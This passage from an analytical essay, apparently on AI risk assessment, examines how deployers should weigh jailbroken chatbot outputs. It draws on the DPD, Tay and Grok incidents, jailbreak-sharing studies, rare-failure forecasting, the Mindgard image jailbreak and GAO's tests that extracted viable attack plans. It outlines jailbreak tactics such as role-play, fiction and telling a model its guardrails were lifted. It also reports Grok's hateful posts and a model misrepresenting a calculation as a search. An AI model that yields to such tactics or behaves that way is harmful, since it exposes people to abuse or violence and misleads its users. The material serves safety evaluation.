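It is fair to reply that companies are made up of people. An employee who loses a job over a viral post, or receives abuse from strangers, has been harmed, and the shop should record that harm like any other. Shareholders have a weaker claim because they accept commercial risks in return for profits. Much of what they lose also goes to someone else, since a customer who leaves DPD in disgust will pay another courier to carry their parcels.

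Some reputational losses are also deserved. A restaurant loses money when a critic accurately describes a bad meal, but few people would call the review a harm to the public. Beauchamp's post was likewise useful to other customers because it showed that the chatbot was no help with a missing parcel. If DPD counted the resulting loss of business as harm, its staff could reduce the total by discouraging truthful complaints as well as by fixing the chatbot.

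The best argument for counting reputational damage is that lost trust can hurt people who had nothing to do with the company or the prank. If bad publicity puts them off a service that would have helped them, they are worse off. The damage could also spread to other companies' chatbots. The subtitle of *The AI Double Standard* is *Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One*, and Gizmodo used the Watsonville prank as its "case in point" that customer service chatbots often aren't very helpful.

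But losing trust in a chatbot can also protect people. OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) describes a passenger who lost money by believing the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. A tribunal held the airline responsible. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong trade-in price, though the dealership later honoured it. Both customers would have been better off trusting the chatbot less. A deployer that wants to record lost trust as an injury should therefore be able to say who stayed away and what they missed. For example, lost trust would qualify if a clinic's patients stopped using its booking chatbot after a scandal and missed appointments as a result.

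### The circularity objection

Suppose people are angry with the shop only because they believe its chatbot harmed someone. If the shop counts the slur as a harm because people are angry, its reasoning is circular. By that reasoning, enough outrage could make any output count as a harm, including one in a forged screenshot.

Public outrage at an output can't show that the output hurt anyone, but the loss it causes the company is still real. A false rumour about rats can empty a restaurant, and the owner loses as much money as if the rats existed. An assessment should likewise record the company's loss without treating it as evidence that the output hurt anyone.

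The circularity remains even if the public is right. If the chatbot had sent the slur to a child and people were angry about that, the shop would already have recorded the child's injury. Adding the lost sales to the same total would make this publicized injury look larger than an identical injury to a child whose parents told nobody.

In practice, the public often isn't angry about harm. The BBC described people "gleefully" sharing Beauchamp's post. They seem to have been laughing at DPD for deploying a chatbot that would call the company useless, whether or not they thought the poem had hurt anyone. Some may have concluded that a company so careless with its chatbot would be careless with their parcels. That reasoning isn't circular and may even be correct, but it doesn't identify anyone the output injured.

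### A separate entry for business costs

Reputational loss therefore belongs in a separate entry for business costs, linked to the event that caused it. Anyone the event injured in other ways, including employees, belongs in the record of injuries. The table shows how this rule applies to the shop's slur and the real cases.

| Event | Record of injuries | Business costs |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's slur, never posted | None | Trivial computing expense |
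| The same slur, posted and widely shared | Anyone the post hurts, such as an employee who receives abuse | Staff time and any lost sales |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville | None shown | Staff time and a period without the chatbot |
| DPD | A customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel | Staff time, a disabled chatbot and any lost sales |
| Air Canada | A passenger who lost money on a fare | Compensation and the cost of the case |

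Business costs still matter when the entries are kept separate. The shop may reasonably spend more on preventing an embarrassing screenshot than on preventing a minor injury, because a small company can go bankrupt. But the accounts should show a manager which of the two the money is for.

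## Whether other users will meet the same failure

A screenshot shows what a chatbot wrote to somebody else, and customers have more reason to worry if it might write the same thing to them. If the shop's chatbot could use the slur in an ordinary conversation about a late parcel, the adversary has found a fault that will sooner or later cause it to insult a customer.

A failure that an attacker elicits in a private session can also reach other users in three ways. Other people may copy the attack, the attacker's messages may change what the system shows to everyone else, or ordinary users may trigger the same failure by accident. Each of these depends on different facts about the system, so the fact that one person can get an output does not mean that anyone can.

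### Shared attacks

People have traded jailbreaks online since ChatGPT came out. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 user accounts. Most sharers seem to have been amateurs, since 632 accounts shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept working on theirs for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 jailbreaks in 250 days.

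Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these groups over 42 days. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts each, on average. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and soon stop using the rest. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

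These figures count what people posted, and measuring how often people used it requires conversation logs. *WildChat* (2024) is a collection of over a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free website, and many of the jailbreaks in it are exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most common appear 9,845 times together. The one with the most users, 531, appears 2,337 times and worked about 16% of the time, while the other six worked between 38% and 71% of the time.

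In this count, a jailbreak "worked" if an automatic filter flagged the chatbot's response as toxic, which doesn't show that the response injured anyone. Most of the users' own toxic messages were sexual, so many of these people probably wanted erotica. The website required no account and people had shared links to it on Reddit, so it may have attracted more jailbreakers than a typical chatbot would. Later figures for shared attacks are much lower. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports success rates of 2.8% for attacks found on Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, though it tested different prompts on different models.

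Anyone who copies a jailbreak to get forbidden content is another adversary. Sharing a jailbreak therefore increases N, the number of would-be attackers in the misuse formula, and probably their chance of success, but it doesn't by itself expose a customer who asks about a parcel to that content. In the earlier invented example, 200 people who wanted an easily found recipe added 0.2 injuries a year. If a shared jailbreak attracted 2,000 such people and 90% of them succeeded, the recipe would add 3.6 injuries a year, while the slur would still add none.

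Shared jailbreaks sometimes reach people who aren't adversaries. Shen and colleagues noticed users packaging a jailbreak with a model and offering the result on websites, where visitors could come across forbidden content without jailbreaking the model themselves. A joke prompt can also go viral among people who don't know that it weakens a safeguard.

### Attacks that change what other people see

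Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company already had a chatbot in China with 40 million users, and it had prepared Tay with filters, stress tests and user studies. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating racially charged remarks and eventually producing its own. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account, though that total includes harmless tweets.

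Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but also admitted "a critical oversight", and said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. PCWorld pointed out that Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay learned the phrases it repeated.

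Tay posted in public, so strangers saw the phrases it repeated even if it never learned them. If it did learn them, it could also have used them in reply to somebody who had only said hello. The offensive tweets that Tay composed itself suggest that it did more than repeat, but they don't prove that it was learning, because users may have provoked those too.

The Grok episode of July 2025 is better documented. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X to people who tag it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. After a troll account with a Jewish surname called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists", Grok said on 8 July that people with such surnames keep appearing in extreme left-wing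 activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When another asked why, it described measures used in the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

That evening xAI paused Grok's replies. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement on Grok's account that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it.

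Musk and xAI then gave different explanations. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which puts much of the blame on users. In a fuller statement, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI mostly blamed its own update. Late on 7 July, a code change had restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI found that these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The company removed the old code, reworked the system and published its new instructions.

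If xAI is right, someone who joined a thread could get a hateful reply because of what a stranger had written there earlier. This would be closer to a prompt injection than to a jailbreak. Engadget also reports that Grok produced some of the offensive posts without any prompting, so the failure didn't always depend on an adversary.

In both cases the public could read the posts, including people who belonged to the groups they insulted, so neither case meets the second of the two conditions that define the hard case. Both are good evidence that a chatbot that posts in public can injure strangers, but poor evidence that a slur in a closed chat window does. People who cite Tay to argue that private jailbreaks are harmful also need to explain how the output would reach other people.

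Besides public posting, a failure could reach other users through training. Some companies train their models on users' ratings, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed with two small models that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could change what the retrained model told everyone. The study simulated the retraining, so it doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot. Shared memory could have a similar effect. If the shop's chatbot kept notes on each conversation and consulted them in the next, an adversary could get a slur into the notes, and the chatbot could repeat it to another customer.

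The shop can check whether its chatbot ever posts in public, whether anyone trains the model on its conversations, and whether it shares memory between customers. If it does none of these, an adversary's messages have no obvious way to reach anyone else.

### The same failure by chance

Suppose a failure has probability p each time an ordinary user sends a query, and users send n queries. The expected number of failures is

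np

Each query passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the results for a failure that happens once in 10 million queries.

| Queries, n | Expected failures, np | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically 100% |

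It is easy to confuse the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and fails once in a million. They equate the chance of at least one failure in a day with np, the number of queries times the failure rate, which is 1. The expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days bring several failures and others bring none. np is a good approximation of that chance only when it is small.

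If the shop's chatbot receives 100,000 queries a year, the shop can expect this failure about once a century and might reasonably ignore it. But if 10,000 such shops use the same underlying model and share the fault, they receive a billion queries a year, and about 100 customers a year will meet the failure. The company that supplies the model therefore has a reason to fix it even if no individual shop does.

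The result is very different if the failure needs an input that no ordinary user would write. Suppose the slur appears only after one particular string of 40 random characters. A keyboard has about 95 characters, so there are roughly 10^79 such strings. If a billion customers each typed 40 random characters, the expected number of failures would be about 10^−70, and real customers are even less likely to type the string because they type words. The string could therefore work every time for the adversary and still not affect other customers.

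This rules out only the adversary's own way of reaching the slur, though, and a customer might reach it with a quite different message. To test how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without designing the rephrasings as attacks. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst rephrasing raised that to 1.5 in a thousand. All these questions asked for something harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that innocent users are at risk. But the rephrasings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, and they differed only in ways that two people's wording might.

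Repeating a question can also elicit harmful output, because a model can answer differently each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 questions when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. The adversary who got the slur on the 21st attempt may therefore have succeeded through luck as much as skill.

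To apply an adversary's result to other users, it helps to split p into two parts:

p = r × f

Here r is the share of ordinary queries similar enough to the adversary's input that they could trigger the failure, and f is the chance that such a query does trigger it. If one query in a million is similar enough and one in ten of those fails, p is 1 in 10 million, as in the table. An adversary's session can be good evidence about f but almost none about r.

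### Estimating rare failures before release

One way to estimate p is to test a model on messages that real users have sent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replaces the old model's last response in recent conversations with one from a new model, then counts the new model's failures. Because the messages come from real users, this method doesn't require a separate estimate of r. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

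A few predictions were off by much more. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the announcement, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common after GPT-5.4's release as they had predicted. The model was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They also excluded business accounts and traffic from other companies' products, so their rates may not hold for customers using a shop's chatbot built on an OpenAI model.

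Rare failures are hard to measure mainly because tests include too few conversations. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit could still happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. A one-in-ten-million failure would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They measured this for each test query, looked at how quickly the highest values rose as they added queries, and assumed that the trend would continue. The method has four steps:

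1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

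The final p is a forecast for the most dangerous query among the n. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and is forecast to fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

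| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failure and might conclude that the model was safe. According to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 50 tries.

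Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes the figure was 72%. They also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the dangerous answer, which is the formula for chance failures with a different p for each query:

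1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

This is closer to what a deployer wants to know, but forecasts made with 1,000 test queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 can still distinguish one failure a year from a million, but not one from ten. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific sentence rather than of any useful answer, because that takes much less compute. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, so a company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would be relying on the trend to hold over a millionfold increase.

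The most important limit for this question is that the test queries must be typical of later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt to the model's refusals. Their queries about dangerous substances were all attempts to extract instructions, so those forecasts describe what happens as attackers make more attempts. To forecast what will happen to people asking about parcels, the shop would have to test queries about parcels.

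A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing whose queries it describes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often machine-generated prompts make models write far too much or repeat themselves. The rates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates among real users.

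### The viral prompt and the violent images

It can be hard to tell an ordinary user's input from an adversary's. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had used a simple instruction to get violent and sexual images from ChatGPT. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), the instruction was a slightly altered version of a popular prompt that people had been using as a joke. The images included scenes of sexual violence and severe injury that the researchers had not described. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, calling the instruction completely innocent.

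OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" after investigating what it called a trend, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). Mindgard said small changes to the prompt still got past the new safeguards.

Mindgard's later account, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published in July, makes the instruction sound less innocent. The company says it changed only "a word or two" of the viral prompt, but also that the prompt told ChatGPT its guardrails had been lifted and it could generate images without restriction. Someone who writes that is at least testing the limits, even if they never mention blood.

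Mindgard also has a commercial reason to present the failure as easy and common. It sells this kind of testing, and its page about the images opens with a question about whether the reader has an AI product going live. The failure was probably real, since OpenAI investigated and added safeguards, but that doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet it.

Some other users might meet the same failure, because the original prompt was already popular and people who share a joke often change a word or two of it. If a million people used the prompt, one in 1,000 changed it in the wrong way, and a tenth of those changes worked, 100 people would see such an image. These numbers are invented, and Mindgard's account includes no real ones. But someone sharing the joke seems much more likely to make this change than to type 40 particular random characters.

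The usual argument from consent is also weaker here than in the case of the slur. The shop's adversary spent an evening trying to get a particular word they already had in mind. A teenager who tells an image generator to do whatever it likes has agreed to be surprised, but hardly to see a realistic picture of a sexual assault. A deployer that treated every such user as an adversary would overlook harm to someone who didn't expect the image.

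Mindgard then tried the same approach on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers sent a video of it working, but that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both may be right, since a prompt that worked one time in five would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Neither Axios nor Mindgard has reported how many times it tried, so readers can't tell whether the prompt works one time in five or one in 500.

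### What a tester should report

A tester who reports a few simple facts about a failure can make it much easier to judge whether other users will meet it. The examples in this table are invented.

| What to report | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the input | It helps the deployer estimate r | The full conversation, with a note that the request for a gruesome picture was a joke and used no special wording |
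| Repeatability | It gives an estimate of f | The same input failed in 7 of 50 new sessions |
| Number of attempts | It shows how much searching came first | The tester tried 300 other inputs, and the system refused them all |

The tester should give the deployer the exact input, because descriptions such as "simple" and "innocent" are matters of opinion. For example, Mindgard's prompt looks very different given the public detail that "guardrails had been lifted". The deployer also needs every earlier message in the conversation, since a harmless final request may work only because of what came before it. This is not a reason to publish the input, which would help other adversaries.

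To measure repeatability, the tester should start a new session for each attempt and record refusals as well as harmful outputs. It also helps to try a few plain rewordings of the prompt. If they produce the harmful output about as often as the original, the exact wording probably doesn't matter much, and an ordinary user is more likely to find a prompt that produces it. The tester should also note the date and model version, because a company may change its safeguards between tests.

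The number of attempts matters because a determined tester will sometimes succeed by luck. Someone who tries 1,000 different prompts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a slur, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the tester reports only the successful prompt, it will look like a reliable attack, though it is no better than the other 999. Running it another 50 times would probably not produce another slur.

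Even a careful tester can only guess at r, but the shop can search its logs for similar messages from ordinary customers. If it finds none among a year's 100,000 messages, it can be about 95% confident that r is below 3 in 100,000. If f is one in ten, it should expect at most about one such failure every three years.

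## What an elicited output shows about the system

The deployer may learn something from an elicited output even if no ordinary customer ever runs into the failure and the adversary never uses or publishes the output. People who argue this way usually make two claims. The first, about capability, is that if a well-meaning tester can get a workable plan for an attack, so can somebody who intends to carry it out. The second, about control, is that the company tried to stop its system from producing such plans and failed.

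The slur written by the shop's chatbot supports the claim about control, because it broke the shop's rule. It is not evidence for the claim about capability, since everybody already knew that a language model could write a slur.

### Alexander's argument about control

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made an early version of the argument about control in December 2022, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had trained the chatbot partly on human feedback, meaning that people rated its answers and training made the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI plainly didn't want it to make racist remarks or explain how to make illegal drugs, but users got it to do such things within days, often by asking for fiction or giving it a role to play.

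A leading AI company had every commercial reason to prevent those outputs and couldn't. Alexander thought this was a bad sign in general, however much readers cared about the outputs themselves. Alexander worried mainly about later systems, and said that people in the field freely admitted they had no better method in reserve for much more powerful AIs.

This argument doesn't require a victim, so it holds even if the user asked for the output. But its strength depends on how hard the company tried to prevent such output. If the shop's only safeguard was one line of instructions, the slur mostly shows that the shop made little effort. If a company spent a year building a safeguard and somebody got past it in an evening, the output is much stronger evidence that the company can't control its system.

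Alexander's argument was also easier to generalise in 2022, when much the same training protected every subject and a failure in one was fairly good evidence about the others. Companies now defend some subjects far more heavily than others. For example, Anthropic runs extra filters for dangerous biology, while OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language. Getting a model to produce a slur is therefore weak evidence that it would help a poisoner. Harmful output on a heavily defended subject would be much stronger evidence.

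### The Government Accountability Office's tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has since tested both claims on dangerous content. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests that the agency ran that spring on the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, which GAO released on 18 November.

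After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios. Investigators sought help building an explosive device to cause mass casualties in one, and help attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm in the other. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which plan.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised based on each system's answers. They planned to end a test when the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours if it never did.

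Each of the four took less than 12 hours. In every case the prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals, deleted information or a suspended account, and the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. One platform locked the investigators' account only after giving them the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

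GAO then checked whether the plans would work, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad. GAO could not check every step because of safety and time constraints. According to Brinsa, GAO called a plan viable if somebody could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied. The police might still stop somebody able to carry out such a plan, so calling it viable does not mean that an attack would succeed.

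The plans also contained mistakes. In the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) mentions one that put roads in the wrong places. The investigators noticed this, and an attacker who visited the site probably would too.

The tests are good evidence that these safeguards could fail against people without special expertise, but poor evidence of how often they fail. GAO tested each platform once. If the real chance of success were 47%, four successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The results are even weaker evidence about any single platform, and they don't support ranking the companies.

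All four companies replied that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that GAO's paid American account had a "lower risk profile" and so was subject to different moderation rules. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes that any one of them can be defeated.

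These replies don't contradict the findings, though the improvements may well be real. A later model might have resisted the same investigators, but the only way to find out is to repeat the tests.

### The missing control group

The companies' most serious objection was that GAO had no control group. According to Raw Story, they argued that the tests couldn't show whether the investigators would have found the same material with a search engine. If the investigators would have, the platforms added little to the danger.

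GAO acknowledges in its online summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. An attacker who saves weeks of work has gained something, even if every fact was already public. But GAO measured only how long the work took with the platforms. Without a control group, the weeks or months are an estimate that readers have no way to check.

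A proper comparison would not have been hard to design. GAO could have recruited, say, 60 people with no relevant training and given half of them a chatbot and the other half only a search engine. After 12 hours, experts would have graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The difference between the groups' scores would have been a direct estimate of uplift. One reason to use a few investigators instead may be that this design requires asking 60 members of the public to plan a massacre.

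The objection applies only to the claim about capability. If the search engine group had done just as well, the platforms would have added nothing to the danger, but four companies would still have tried and failed to stop their systems from giving this help. According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, drew this conclusion when he called the products "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

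When a failure of control produces only harmless or easily found content, I don't expect it to help a terrorist much today. It matters mainly as a warning about what the same safeguards would let through if a later model could provide information that can't be found with a search engine.

### Why evidence is different from injury

When a car maker drives a new model into a concrete barrier and the dummy's head hits the steering wheel, nobody is hurt. It would be absurd to record a death, but the maker shouldn't sell the car unchanged either, since it now knows what would happen to a real driver. If the maker repeats the test nine times with the same result, it has still found only one fault.

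GAO's tests were similar. The investigators did not intend to attack anything, so the plans injured nobody, but the tests showed what someone who did could have obtained.

A jailbreak is informative about deployment only if the tester behaves as real users would. It is fairly good evidence about deliberate misuse, because a terrorist would also lie to the chatbot and keep trying after a refusal, but much weaker evidence about what happens to ordinary customers, who do neither.

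Unlike a wrecked car, a workable plan extracted in a test can still be dangerous afterward, because the tester now has it. GAO dealt with this by withholding its prompts and the details of the attacks. A hobbyist who keeps the plan on a laptop, or posts it to prove a point, creates a risk that did not exist before the test. The deployer should record that risk separately from whatever the test revealed.

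### How much one more jailbreak should change

How much a deployer learns from a demonstration depends on what it already believed. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The table applies the rule to two claims about the same system, using invented numbers. In the first column, a tester reports a new jailbreak. In the second, experts judge that novices using the chatbot produced workable plans, while a control group with a search engine did much worse.

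| | Another jailbreak | Verified content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A determined user can get past the safeguards | The system gives novices substantial help that a search engine would not |
| Belief before | 98% | 5% |
| Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of the evidence if the claim is false | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Ratio | 18 | 20 |
| **Belief after** | **99.9%** | **51%** |

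The two pieces of evidence are almost equally strong, with likelihood ratios of 18 and 20. But the jailbreak raises the deployer's confidence by only two percentage points, because the deployer was already nearly certain, while the verified content raises it by 46. If each claim, when true, meant ten expected injuries a year, the jailbreak would raise the estimate from 9.8 to about 10, and the verified content would raise it from 0.5 to about 5.

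A starting belief of 98% that a system can be jailbroken is reasonable for most systems. Human contestants beat all 12 of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025, and according to an earlier GAO publication, researchers claimed to have circumvented a new system's safeguards one day after its release. That figure would be too high for a system whose safeguards had survived months of serious attacks, so a jailbreak of that system would provide significant new information about it.

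The example also shows how much the missing control group weakens GAO's evidence. If people with only a search engine would often have produced plans that the experts approved, the chance of the evidence when the claim is false might be 0.4 instead of 0.03. The ratio would then fall from 20 to 1.5, and the deployer's belief would rise from 5% to only about 7%. The right figure is probably higher than 7%, because GAO's comparison of hours with weeks or months should add some support, but the verification alone can't determine it.

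### Time as a graded measure

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across a whole range of forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one. If almost every system can be broken, the fact that someone has broken a particular one tells us little about it. The time it took is more informative, and the Institute measures this in hours of expert work.

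The testers needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to do the same with another model released six months later. A count of successful jailbreaks would not show this improvement, because each model would have one.

Those figures are a year old and come from two models, so they don't show how long current systems would last. Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of safety. Seven hours of work might deter a bored teenager but not a state intelligence service. Once an expert has found a method, others may be able to copy it in seconds.

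GAO's 12-hour figure is not comparable with the Institute's figures. GAO timed how long people posing as novices took to produce a whole attack plan, and it warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

A sharp fall in the effort needed to break a system can matter a great deal, even to a deployer that already knew the system was breakable. In the earlier invented example of a rare technical capability, five would-be attackers each had a 2% chance of extracting it, which added ten expected injuries a year. If somebody discovers a trick that raises each attacker's chance to 50%, the expected number rises 25-fold, to 250 a year.

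### The difficulty of judging harmful output

All this assumes that a deployer can recognise a harmful output. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that this has become much harder. Researchers once studied attacks on systems with narrow tasks, such as spam filters, whose mistakes anyone could see. A chatbot writes free text on any subject, and whether the text is harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

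It is unclear what counts as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can ask a model to repeat harmful text, which reveals no meaningful new weakness. Similarly, when an adversary dictates a slur letter by letter to a shop's chatbot, the output shows little more than the chatbot's ability to copy.

Researchers often use another language model to judge the outputs, because there are too many for people to read. Such judges can count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the system. If a company uses the same model to block harmful outputs and to count them, it will count none, however bad its safeguards are, because it has already blocked every output the model would classify as harmful.

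Human judges without expertise also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one, which is why GAO's use of a bomb squad commander was worth the trouble. Few testers can do the same. Most reported jailbreaks come with no evidence that the content was any good, so a deployer should treat its quality as unproven.

Rando and colleagues think it is valuable to show that someone can manipulate a model into producing harmful content when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure the harmfulness exactly. They object to treating a vague category as a precise measurement. A deployer makes this mistake when it adds up "harmful outputs" and reports the total to one decimal place.

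### One entry for each demonstration

The companies' replies to GAO show how misleading a count of outputs can be, since the investigators still got the outputs they were seeking despite the favourable counts. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses in the tests and found that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. One company, which may also have been OpenAI, told GAO that about a third of the answers to more than 300 prompts were benign, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop reports that Walsh described this as "almost showing off their safeguards".

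The percentage of bad responses depends heavily on how the tester asks. GAO's investigators would have halved it by putting another 325 harmless questions to ChatGPT, and made it about nine times as high by asking for the same plan in 30 short instalments instead of three long ones. Neither change would have made the plan more or less dangerous.

A deployer should record a demonstration once, as a change to its estimate of the risk. The entry should give the estimate before and after, the evidence for the change, the system version and the date. Further outputs that exploit the same fault belong under the same entry and should change the estimate only if they reveal something new, such as better content or a much quicker method. If each output counted as a separate harm, a company whose staff extracted 10,000 outputs during testing would appear to have caused 10,000 harms.

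The entry for the shop's slur would be very short because the slur doesn't change the estimate. The shop already believed that a patient user could get its chatbot to write the word, and the word was unlikely to injure anyone who went looking for it.

Unlike an injury, a risk can also shrink. If the deployer repairs the fault and competent testers then fail to reproduce the output, the deployer should lower its estimate of the risk. A promise that the next model is safer justifies running that test, but the estimate should not change until someone has run it.

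## Whether tolerating these outputs weakens norms

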